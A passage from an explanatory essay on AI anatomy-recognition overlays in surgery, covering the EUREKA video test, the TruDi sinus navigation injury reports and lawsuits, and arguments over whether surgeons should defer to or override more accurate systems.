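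The fall among certified surgeons was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). A separate test of whether the overlay affected certified and uncertified surgeons differently was significant for this clip (p = 0.035), but not for either ureter clip. Across three such tests, chance alone produces at least one result below 0.05 about 14% of the time, and the study did not correct for this. Ryu and colleagues suggest that an overlay may sometimes disrupt the way an experienced surgeon usually searches the picture, but they call this speculative. If a larger study confirmed it, hospitals would have a reason to let surgeons switch the overlay off.

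Certified surgeons were no better than uncertified ones at noticing the ureter injuries. In the routine clip, with both groups combined, 10 of the 53 certified surgeons recognised the injury (19%), compared with 37 of the 97 uncertified ones (38%). In the difficult clip, about 39% of both certified and uncertified surgeons recognised it. The study was not designed to test this difference, and one clip can't establish that certified surgeons are worse at spotting injuries. But the results count against the assumption that an experienced surgeon will notice whatever the software misses, and both the human-decides rule and the human-veto rule depend on that assumption.

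### How far to trust the result

One of the ten authors works for Anaut, and the lead author had previously received research funding from the company. A Japanese endoscopy foundation paid for this study. According to the paper, the employee helped with methods and resources but took no part in judging outcomes, analysing the data or interpreting the results. These are reasonable safeguards, but they don't cover the choice of clips. The paper explains how three certified surgeons selected the two clips without injuries, but not how the team chose the three with injuries. A system could do well on some injuries and poorly on others, and adding more surgeons would not make up for having only one case of each situation.

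No one has published a pixel-by-pixel test of the ureter model the team used. A related EUREKA model for hysterectomies had a Dice score of about 0.51.

Watching a clip is also much easier than operating. The participants had no instruments to control, and they knew that some clips contained adverse events. Three of the five clips did, whereas a surgeon may perform a hundred bowel operations without injuring a ureter. The overlay's advantage could shrink when the surgeon is busy and expects no injury, or it could grow, because a distracted surgeon might miss more without it.

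The test also could not measure prevention. The researchers told participants to click when they believed an injury had occurred, not when they expected one. In a real operation, a surgeon who sees the coloured ureter might stay away from it and avoid the injury. But the benefit of better recognition alone would be modest in absolute terms. If 1% of operations injured the ureter and recognition improved by 20 percentage points, surgeons would notice two more injuries in every 1,000 operations. Noticing each one could spare a patient days of undiagnosed leakage, if the surgeon acted on it.

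### Live use in hernia repair

Japan's health ministry approved a version called EUREKAα for live surgery in April 2024. It marks loose connective tissue, so the approval doesn't cover the ureter and pancreas overlays that the 150 surgeons saw. *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence* (Mita, Mineta and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in keyhole repair of groin hernias. One certified surgeon performed 454 repairs without the software, averaging 48.6 minutes, and 54 with it, averaging 38.6 minutes. Complications didn't differ significantly.

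The study was not randomised. The hospital introduced the software in May 2025 and used it in all eligible operations from then on, while the operations without it went back to February 2020. The surgeon therefore had more experience by the time the software was introduced. Mita and colleagues matched 53 pairs of patients for age, weight, other illnesses and type of hernia, and the difference remained at about ten minutes, but the matching did not account for when the operations took place. A comparison with the last 54 operations before May 2025 would have dealt with this problem better.

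A ten-minute saving is also surprisingly large for an overlay with a sensitivity of 0.53 and a Dice score of 0.46, used by a surgeon who already knew the operation well. The colour may have saved time by helping the assistant who held the camera follow the dissection. The study does show that a team can operate with the overlay on its main screen without an obvious rise in complications, although 54 operations are too few to detect rare ones.

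### Does AI identify anatomy better than surgeons?

An overlay can be useful even if the software is worse at identifying anatomy than the surgeon, because it sometimes detects what the surgeon has missed. Some teams have also compared software with people directly.

An early comparison, from 2022, concerned the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which helps control the vocal cords and runs close to the oesophagus (gullet). Researchers trained a network on more than 3,000 images from 20 oesophagus-removal operations, then tested it on 40 images from eight operations. Its average Dice score of 0.58 was significantly higher than that of certified general digestive surgeons (p = 0.019), but not significantly different from that of oesophageal specialists (p = 0.26). Because the test used only 40 images, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the software equals a specialist, and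 the researchers claimed only that it almost did.

In *Anatomy Segmentation in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023), Kolbinger, Rinner and colleagues asked 28 people to draw boxes around the pancreas in 35 images, only 16 of which showed it. Four AI models did the same task. The models' average intersection over union (IoU), a measure of overlap, ranged from 0.21 to 0.37, and each model did better than at least 26 of the 28 people.

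The software's win is less decisive than it sounds, because the 28 people included medical students and people with no medical training. Even the best model's boxes overlapped poorly with the correct ones. The models had also been trained on images marked by the same team of annotators, so they had an exposure to that team's way of outlining a pancreas that the human participants lacked. Both the models and the people worked from still images, whereas an operating surgeon can move the camera, pull on the tissue and watch how it responds.

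The 2025 review *Application of artificial intelligence in esophageal surgery* reports that a later model by Furube's team achieved an IoU of 0.40 for the right recurrent laryngeal nerve and 0.34 for the left. These correspond to Dice scores of roughly 0.57 and 0.51, which is no obvious advance on the 2022 result, though the images were different. Furube's team also found that surgeons became confident of the nerve's position sooner when software highlighted it, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Surgical Oncology*.

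*Artificial Intelligence in Esophagectomy*, a systematic review from March 2026, concludes that AI can match expert surgeons in selected tasks. It also explains that "real-time" in these studies mainly means the software is fast enough for live video, not that surgeons have used it in live operations. The studies in *Artificial intelligence in esophageal cancer*, a review from October 2026, included a small evaluation of people watching video but did not show that AI guidance benefited patients.

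On some structures, software agrees with specialists' markings more closely than non-specialists do, but none of these comparisons shows that the software identifies anatomy better than specialists do.

### Experts supply the answer key

Such comparisons could not easily show that software is better than specialists, because the scores measure only agreement with experts' markings. Software that correctly marks a nerve the experts overlooked gets a lower score for it.

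Kinoshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem in *An artificial intelligence-based nerve recognition model is useful as surgical support technology*. Their group, which included Anaut staff, built a model to mark nerves in rectal surgery. Three surgeons, and an artist they had taught to recognise nerves, marked the training images. Nobody could examine the marked tissue under a microscope, so the group calls the structures "nerve-like".

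The same study tested how well doctors could mark the nerves that expert colorectal surgeons had recognised in a scene. Colorectal specialists scored an average of 11.75 out of 12, and other digestive surgeons averaged 5.17. The specialists probably know these nerves better, but because the answers came from other colorectal surgeons, the test can't distinguish accuracy from agreement within the specialty.

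The people who draw the reference outlines are not always experts either. According to Carstens, Rinner and colleagues (2023) in *The Dresden Surgical Anatomy Dataset for Abdominal Organ Segmentation*, three medical students with basic experience of keyhole surgery outlined the images used in the pancreas comparison, and a physician with three years' experience reviewed their work. Kolbinger and colleagues describe the same annotators as having "substantial experience" and give the reviewer four years. Some of the 28 participants may have known the anatomy better than the students did. However, participants with more surgical experience generally scored higher against the outlines, which would be unlikely if the outlines were badly wrong.

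Some structures are also harder to mark than others. Software merged the students' outlines, and the merged versions had an overlap score with the physician's final version of 0.98 for the pancreas but only 0.87 for the ureter. The physician started from the students' work, so two people marking the ureter independently might agree even less.

A claim that software "beats surgeons" usually means that it comes closer to a panel's judgement than individual surgeons do. That can still be valuable, because a panel with time to discuss an image may be more reliable than one tired surgeon in the middle of an operation, and an overlay could give that surgeon something like the panel's judgement. To show that software is better than the panel, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image, such as a tissue sample, a dye that makes the structure glow, or the patient's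 later condition.

In the 150-surgeon test, Ryu and colleagues knew which organ the surgeon had injured because doctors had diagnosed or repaired the injury. They relied on expert opinion only to mark when the injury began and ended. The finding that more surgeons named the correct organ is therefore sounder than a high overlap score would be, despite the small number of clips.

### Whether overlap scores match surgeons' judgement

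Even with a perfect answer key, a higher Dice score might not mean a more useful overlay. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?*, de Jong, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 26 surgeons and trainees to rate 46 overlays in 12 clips of robotic oesophageal surgery, then compared the ratings with a range of computed scores. Surgeons disliked overlays that flickered, and the ratings most closely followed measures of steadiness and overlap scores such as Dice and IoU.

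The match was weaker in the nerve study by Kinoshita and colleagues. Five surgeons rated the usefulness of the overlay in 60 images, and the correlation between their ratings and the Dice scores was 0.519. Dice accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings (0.519² = 0.27). One of the images that surgeons rated most useful had a Dice score of just 0.51. Nerves are so thin that a slight shift in the outline greatly reduces the overlap, but a surgeon can still see where the nerve runs.

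Average scores can also hide brief but serious mistakes. Surgeons in the study by de Jong and colleagues complained about overlays that labelled the airway as a nerve or as the sac around the heart, but these errors barely affected the computed scores. Suppose a 20-second clip has 500 frames, and the overlay has a Dice score of 0.80 in all but 12 of them. In those 12 frames, which last about half a second, it colours entirely the wrong structure and scores zero. The average falls only to 0.78, but half a second may be long enough to mislead a surgeon who is about to cut.

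Surgeons' ratings are also an imperfect standard. The least experienced participants gave higher ratings, and their ratings followed the computed scores less closely. In the EUREKA test, uncertified surgeons seemed to gain the most from the overlay. If the same is true of beginners, the surgeons an overlay helps most may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

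## Injury reports after AI was added to a sinus surgery system

Most of the evidence on anatomy recognition comes from recorded video, where a mistake can't harm anyone. The TruDi Navigation System, by contrast, has guided surgeons through patients' sinuses since 2018, and the company that sold it added machine learning in 2021. Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found that the FDA had received far more reports of malfunctions and injuries after the change than before. The increase is a good reason to investigate the system, but it doesn't show that the AI hurt anyone.

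### What TruDi does

Sinus surgeons pass instruments through the nostrils and work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. TruDi shows the surgeon where the instrument's tip is on a scan of the patient's head.

A 2023 FDA clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes how the system tracks an instrument. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor in the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgical team uses a probe to match the patient's face to the scan, and a tracker on the forehead compensates for head movements. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan. If the sensor is badly calibrated or the face and scan don't match, the icon appears in the wrong place on a picture that otherwise looks normal. The system's accuracy specification is 2 mm, and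 it achieved 1.2 mm in simulated use.

Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two AI features on 30 September 2021. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan and alerts the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath finds the shortest route that doesn't cross bone (Acclarent, 2022).

As the company describes them, neither feature calculates the instrument's position. Magnetic tracking did that both before and after 2021. The AI could still have contributed to the reported injuries, most of which allegedly involved wrong information about the instrument's position. If TruSeg outlined a structure a few millimetres from its true place, the warning could come too late, and a surgeon might reasonably describe this as an error in the instrument's position. The update that added the AI could also have introduced a fault unrelated to the AI into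 the tracking software.

### The reports and the lawsuits

In the roughly three years before AI was added to the system, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case a surgeon mistakenly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. All these reports are unconfirmed.

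Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery caused a clot and then a stroke. Surgeons later removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had the same procedure in May 2023, also with Dean and TruDi, and had a stroke that day. Because the two cases share a surgeon, a procedure and a navigation system, it is hard to tell from them whether the system or something else they have in common contributed to the strokes.

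Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that it set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Dean was a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he couldn't comment. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

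The 80% figure means little without knowing what the company measured. If it was the share of points on the scan that the software labelled correctly, 80% would be very poor for a small structure such as an artery, since most of the scan is background. A Dice score of 0.80 would be respectable compared with the scores of the overlays for gallbladder and bowel surgery. Neither measure would show how accurately the system locates the instrument, which is measured in millimetres.

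Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Integra also said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and the AI or the navigation system as a whole.

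A Texas appeals court decision shows how little Ralph's lawyers knew about the cause two years after her operation. As Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, recounts, Ralph wanted to question an Acclarent representative under oath before deciding whether to sue. She named three possible causes:

- negligence by the surgeon, including in how he used the device
- negligence by the doctor who was monitoring her nerves during surgery
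- a defect in the navigation system, particularly in its use of AI

Her lawyer said evidence from Dean and the monitoring company had been inconclusive. The court refused the request because she hadn't shown why she needed the testimony before filing a lawsuit. It did not decide what had caused the stroke.

No ruling on the cause in either case appears to have been published since February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026), an entry created in June about Fernihough's operation, records her allegations and the companies' denials but no outcome.

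### Why the counts don't give a rate

The total number of reports rose from eight to at least 100. Judging whether operations became more dangerous would require the number of operations in each period, which no public source gives. The first two US hospitals or clinics used the system on 16 April 2018 (Johnson & Johnson, 2018), so use must have started low. By September 2023, a single recall covered 141 units in 29 states and Washington, DC.

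Suppose, purely for illustration, that surgeons used TruDi in 4,000 operations before the AI features. Eight reports would be 2 per 1,000 operations. The rate afterwards depends entirely on the second invented number:

| Invented number of operations after AI | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 5 | Higher |
| 50,000 | 100 | 2 | Equal |
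| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | Lower |

The rate of injury reports per operation would have stayed the same only if surgeons performed 12.5 times as many operations with the system after the AI launch as before it. The later period was only about a fifth longer, so they would have needed to perform roughly ten times as many operations per month. Such large growth is possible for a product that started with no users, but it is also plausible that the rate of reports increased.

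The injury numbers are even less certain. There was only one injury report before the AI features were added, so the underlying average over the same period could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 5.6 reports (95% confidence interval).

A higher rate of reports might not mean a higher rate of problems either. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, hospitals and the company reported one problem in ten before the AI features were added and one in four afterwards. The eight early reports would represent 80 problems in 4,000 operations, and the 100 later reports would represent 400 problems in 20,000. Both are 20 per 1,000, so the true rate would not have changed.

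Reporting may have increased, partly because Acclarent asked customers to report any problems when it recalled some of its equipment in 2023. Lawsuits also give patients, doctors and companies a reason to look again at old complications. The Reuters article can't have affected reports up to November 2025, but it may affect later ones, as may advertising by law firms. Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* invites patients to come forward even if they aren't sure that TruDi was to blame.

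The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about one incident, and that the reports alone can't establish blame. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only about 8% (at least 115) mention software, algorithms or programming.

### Position errors with other causes

TruDi instruments had shown surgeons false positions before Acclarent added AI. In March 2019 the company recalled suction instruments because faulty calibration made the screen show the tip pointing the wrong way, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0826-2020* (2020).

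In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, the company recalled 1,543 more suction instruments for incorrect calibration. RegDataLab (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery and leakage of the fluid around the brain among the possible consequences, and both injuries later appeared in the reports. Simply comparing the periods before and after the AI launch would attribute any harm from these instruments to the AI.

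The 2023 recall is harder to classify because the FDA's record of it does not mention AI or machine learning. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the screen showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place, and surgeons rely on TruDi for this information. The FDA attributed the error to a "software design change", and the remedy was a newer version of the software. The recall also concerned curettes, whereas both lawsuits concern balloon procedures.

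### What data would settle the question

To calculate the overall injury rate, researchers would need Acclarent or Integra to publish the number of operations by month, software version and type of instrument. They could then compare operations on the same version with the AI features switched on and off, allowing for the difficulty of each operation. They would also need a count of injuries that doesn't depend on someone suspecting the device, such as hospital records of strokes, fluid leaks and eye injuries after all sinus operations. Those records would also allow a comparison with other navigation systems.

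Such comparisons can reveal a higher risk but can't explain an individual injury. To explain one, investigators would need to know what the screen showed at the time. They could compare the displayed position of the instrument with the injury on a later scan, and the software's outline of the artery with the artery itself. If the outline was right but the instrument's displayed position was wrong, the fault would lie in the tracking or the matching of face and scan. If the position was right but the outline was wrong, investigators would suspect the AI. If both were right, they would have to look at how the surgeon used the information.

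These records may not exist for the operations in the two lawsuits. The clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces lists archiving of patient data as a new feature of version 3, which the FDA cleared in July 2023, after both operations.

The same summary reports the accuracy of instrument positions in millimetres but gives no figure for how accurately the software outlines anatomy. The FDA cleared the version based on bench tests and simulated use, without requiring patient data.

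### Recalls of other AI devices

Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault than unconfirmed reports, because a company or the FDA has identified a problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database for 950 cleared AI devices of all kinds. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). 79 of the recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route.

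The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Only about 3.4% of the devices had a first recall within a year, and the paper describes recalls as uncommon. The total also looks larger because each pairing of a recall number with a device was counted separately, so a single fault that affected four devices could add four recalls.

The age of the devices may also have increased the share of early recalls. The search took place in November 2024, so a device cleared at the start of that year could only have had recalls in its first year. The researchers acknowledge limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

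Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls, and delayed or lost functions for 44. Bad software could cause both kinds of failure, but the study did not establish how many came from the AI itself. This distinction matters for TruDi's 2023 recall, because a device that contains AI can have a software fault that the AI did not cause.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. This is a better argument for testing systems like TruDi on patients than the raw count of injury reports, but it doesn't prove that more testing would have prevented the recalls. Companies that test their devices on patient data may also be more careful in other ways.

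### A surgeon held the instrument throughout

TruDi does not move the surgical instruments. In both operations in the lawsuits, a surgeon held the instrument and decided where to put it, as the rule that humans make the decisions requires. If the allegations are true, the rule did not prevent the harm, because the surgeon relied on wrong information about where the instrument was.

Wrong guidance from software can be very hard to notice in sinus surgery. A surgeon removing a gallbladder can check a tube that the software has coloured by looking at it and clearing more tissue from around it. In the sinuses, the carotid artery is hidden from the camera behind bone, which is partly why surgeons use navigation. Ralph's lawyer argues, in Walker's summary, that Dean's notes indicate he didn't realise how close he was to the artery. According to the November 2021 recall notice, the danger likewise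 arises if the surgeon doesn't detect the error.

A surgeon can check the tracking by touching the instrument to a visible landmark and seeing whether the icon on the screen appears at the same spot. This would reveal many calibration errors, but not an artery that the software had outlined in the wrong place. To catch that, the surgeon would have to compare the outlines with the original scan, preferably before surgery. The surgeon would also need to be able to correct the outlines, and the 2023 clearance summary lists manual editing of them as a new feature.

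The case doesn't clearly support the no-AI rule either. That rule would have removed the labels, the warnings and the suggested route, which would have helped if any of them caused the injuries. But it would have left the magnetic tracking and the calibration faults that led to a recall more than two years before the AI was added.

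## Whether to use a more accurate system, and who has the final say

In the TruDi lawsuits, a surgeon allegedly trusted information that was wrong. If software identified anatomy more reliably than surgeons do, a surgeon could also injure a patient by ignoring it. This possibility leads to a general argument for using AI:

1. The system identifies anatomy better than the surgeon.
2. Better identification leads to fewer injuries.
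3. Surgeons ought to use whatever leads to fewer injuries.

If all three premises are true, surgeons ought to use the system, and the no-AI rule is wrong. The human-decides rule survives, because a surgeon can use an overlay and still make every choice. Some writers add a further premise:

4. When people override the system, results get worse.

They conclude that the system should decide, which contradicts the human-decides rule. The premise also counts against the human-veto rule, because a person who stops a machine is overriding it.

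### Average accuracy and the hard case

No comparison has yet established the first premise for specialist surgeons. Even if one did, its average could hide a weakness in difficult operations. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have ordinary anatomy and 100 have unusual anatomy:

| Correct identifications (invented numbers) | Ordinary anatomy (900) | Unusual anatomy (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
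| System | 891 (99%) | 60 (60%) | 951 |
| Surgeon | 873 (97%) | 75 (75%) | 948 |

The system is slightly better overall, but a patient with unusual anatomy would be safer with the surgeon's judgement.

Medical AI does sometimes fail in this way. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes a study in which researchers altered exam questions without changing the reasoning needed to answer them. The accuracy of leading AI systems fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. On tests of reasoning under uncertainty, such systems performed more like medical students than experienced doctors and tended to commit strongly to one answer. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites hospital prediction models that missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries and performed poorly on patients with abnormal vital signs. These systems analysed text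 and patient records, so their failures are only indirect evidence about software that analyses surgical video. But the developers of such software often leave difficult operations out of their data, and when they do, nobody knows how much its accuracy differs on those operations.

A defender of the argument can reply that surgeons fail in hard cases too, and that, given the table, it is sensible to use the system for the 900 ordinary patients. This works if someone can tell the two groups apart in time. Severe inflammation is obvious on the screen, but an unusual arrangement of ducts may not be, and a surgeon who has already recognised it is much less likely to cut the wrong duct.

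Some errors also do more harm than others. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, studied an overlay for operations on the pituitary gland, which surgeons reach through the nose. The overlay marks the sella, the part of the skull base where the surgeon can safely enter. If it leaves out part of the sella, the surgeon may make a smaller opening than necessary, but if it includes tissue outside the sella, the surgeon may cut a carotid artery.

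With the overlay, the more dangerous error fell from 24.6% to 19.8% of the combined marked area for all participants, but only from 24.0% to 23.2% for the experts. A different system could make fewer errors in total but more of the dangerous kind. The first premise should therefore be about harmful errors, which most published accuracy scores don't count separately.

### Whether better identification prevents injuries

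The second premise has been tested most thoroughly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box around suspected polyps on the screen, much as an overlay colours a duct.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies where the doctor finds at least one adenoma (the adenoma detection rate) by 8.1 percentage points. But according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

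One possible reason is that the additional polyps are mostly tiny. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, doctors with AI found more adenomas per patient but no more of the advanced ones, which are more likely to become cancer. Another trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no increase in detection among highly experienced doctors. Finding more polyps also has drawbacks. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which can mean unnecessary procedures and worry without preventing cancer.

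Surgery may be a more favourable case. Bowel cancer takes years to develop, so a trial needs long follow-up to detect any benefit, whereas a surgeon who mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct causes the injury within minutes. Way and colleagues blamed misperception for nearly all the bile duct injuries they studied.

Still, a system could raise its average score by outlining the liver more exactly, much as a colonoscopy system could raise its detection rate by finding tiny polyps. The information also has to change what the surgeon does, and in Way's cases surgeons misread most of the X-rays that showed the injury. The second premise is plausible for a system that distinguishes the two ducts just before the surgeon clips one, if surgeons believe the system when they have misidentified the duct. It is less plausible for a system that is only better at identifying anatomy in general.

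### Whether surgeons have a duty to use AI

The third premise looks like common sense. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, defends a version of it: clinicians have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to treat patients based on the most accurate information available, and it would be unethical to prefer a source they know to be worse. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* raises the possibility that failing to use high-performing AI could eventually breach a doctor's duty of care.

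Berz argues that better statistics alone do not create a duty to use AI. Under English negligence law, she argues, a doctor must act reasonably, which doesn't always require using the method with the best average results. In her view, the duty arises only if an institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge whether it suits the patient. Adoption also takes more than one doctor's decision. Britain's National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for introducing an AI system, 20 of them legally required.

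This objection bears more on who has the duty than on whether the duty exists. A surgeon acting alone can't install an overlay on the hospital's screens. If good evidence showed that an overlay prevented injuries, the hospital would have to explain why it hadn't bought and tested one, and a surgeon would have to explain leaving an approved one switched off.

The philosopher Berman Chan makes a different objection in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. He argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, because they owe patients care that respects their dignity and autonomy. If a "black box" (a system whose reasoning nobody can follow) chose the treatment, neither the doctor nor the AI could explain the choice, so he concludes that doctors should not simply rely on such a system.

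When software identifies anatomy, the surgeon can often explain a decision without knowing how the software works. If the overlay marks a tube as the cystic duct, the surgeon can clear the tissue around it, see its course, and explain the decision by describing the duct. Chan's objection is stronger when the surgeon can't check the overlay, as with an artery behind bone. Even then, some patients might reasonably prefer a lower risk of injury to a better explanation.

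The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine, says that AI should support doctors' decisions without replacing them and that doctors must remain able to decide independently when the AI is unavailable, according to ecancer's *ai tech should augment physician decision making not replace it*. This middle position is compatible with a duty to use AI but not with giving it the final say.

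### When overriding the system helps

Pozzi (2026) distinguishes three views of what clinicians should do when they disagree with the system. Some philosophers hold that clinicians should defer to a system that outperforms them. Others hold that people must be able to overrule it, for example when they can't verify its output, and several ethical and legal guidelines also require this. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose treating the disagreement as a reason to seek a second opinion.

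"Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?", an August 2026 essay in the leading medical journal *JAMA*, supports the case for deference. It argues that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together, and that adding a person to correct the AI's errors will probably make results worse (quoted in Medical Economics).

Two of the four authors have business interests in the question. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs a health technology company. A third, Ezekiel Emanuel, is an oncologist. According to the copy published by Khosla Ventures, the essay covers five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease. None of them is surgery, and epocrates notes in its summary that physical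 procedures keep clinicians involved regardless. The essay's reasoning could still apply to deciding which tube is the cystic duct.

A simple formula shows when it would. Let a be the probability that the system is right. When it is wrong, the surgeon corrects it with probability d, and when it is right, the surgeon wrongly overrides it with probability w. Together they are right with probability

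a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

The first term covers correct answers that the surgeon leaves alone, and the second covers errors that the surgeon corrects. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and the surgeon corrects half of its errors:

| Per 1,000 decisions (a = 0.95, d = 0.5) | w = 0.02 | w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| System right at first | 950 | 950 |
| Errors the surgeon corrects | 25 | 25 |
| Right answers the surgeon overrides | 19 | 47.5 |
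| Right in the end | 956 | 927.5 |

The surgeon improves on the system in the first column (a probability of 0.956) but makes the result worse in the second (0.928), where the surgeon wrongly overrides only one correct answer in 20. The break-even point is about w = 0.026.

In general, the surgeon helps only if d / w is greater than a / (1 − a). If the system is right 95% of the time, the surgeon has to be more than 19 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right, and if it is right 99% of the time, more than 99 times as likely. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for people to improve on it by overriding it, which is why the fourth premise should be taken seriously.

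The formula makes several assumptions:

- Each decision has one right answer, and the system always gives an answer.
- The three probabilities are the same for every patient and hospital.
- The surgeon's vigilance doesn't change as the system becomes more reliable or more familiar.
- All errors are equally harmful.

The second assumption favours the system, because recognition software often performs worse in new hospitals. If a fell from 0.95 to 0.80 while d stayed at 0.5 and w at 0.05, the surgeon and system together would be right 86% of the time, against 80% for the system alone. Allowing overrides would lower accuracy by about two percentage points where the system works well and raise it by six where it works badly. A hospital that doesn't know how well the system works there has a reason to allow them.

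Dropping the last assumption changes the result even more. Suppose the system labels a tube as the cystic duct. If the label is wrong and the surgeon clips the tube, the patient is seriously injured. If the label is right but the surgeon doubts it, the surgeon loses a few minutes clearing more tissue. Let the injury be 20 times as bad as the delay, which is probably an underestimate. Without overrides, the system's 50 errors cause 50 × 20 = 1,000 units of harm. With a surgeon who has w = 0.05, 25 errors remain and there are 47.5 needless delays, so the harm falls to 25 × 20 + 47.5 = 547.5 units, even though the overrides lower the accuracy.

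Ryu and colleagues make a similar point about their test with recorded injuries. In real surgery, suspecting an injury and stopping to check may be good practice, even when there turns out to be no injury.

The calculation reverses if the system warns that the tube is the main bile duct and the surgeon cuts it anyway, because a wrong override then causes the injury. Hospitals could let a surgeon with doubts stop at any time, whatever the software displayed, but require further evidence before the surgeon cuts against a warning, such as an X-ray of the ducts or a colleague's opinion. This rule resembles Kempt and Nagel's proposal. A warning could delay a cut, but the software could not require the surgeon to make one. The rule is practical in gallbladder removal because the surgeon can usually pause before clipping the duct, but during sudden bleeding there may be no time to consult anyone.

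### Experiments on people working with AI

The best-known evidence for the fourth premise is a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, according to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and they were substantial when the AI alone outperformed the person alone.

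The experiments used older systems and covered many fields besides medicine. They are still relevant to the rule that a human decides, because in most of the decision tasks the AI gave a complete answer and the person made the final choice. Another way to work together is to assign some parts of a task to the person and others to the AI in advance, but only three of the more than 100 experiments did this. In surgery, software might continuously scan for the ureter while the surgeon decides where to cut.

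More recent findings conflict. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tests, though it cautions that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. Berz, however, cites a Max Planck study of over 40,000 diagnoses in 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different errors.

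These findings are compatible because pooling a group's answers is different from asking one doctor to accept or reject an answer. Pooling works best when the group's members make different mistakes. The mistakes of surgeons and anatomy software may be too similar for this, because the software can learn experts' misreadings from their markings. The surgeon who is supposed to correct the software may then make the same mistake.

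The pituitary study provides more direct evidence from surgery. Khan and colleagues asked 24 people, six from each of four experience levels, to outline the sella on six images. The participants then saw the AI's outline and could revise their own.

| Group | Dice score alone | Dice score after seeing AI | Images where the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 22.2% |
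| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 16.7% |
| All participants | 70.7% | 77.5% | not given |

The students used the AI's outline most and finished with a higher average score than the experts, who kept their own outline in 61% of images. As the fourth premise predicts, the people who trusted the AI least gained least from it.

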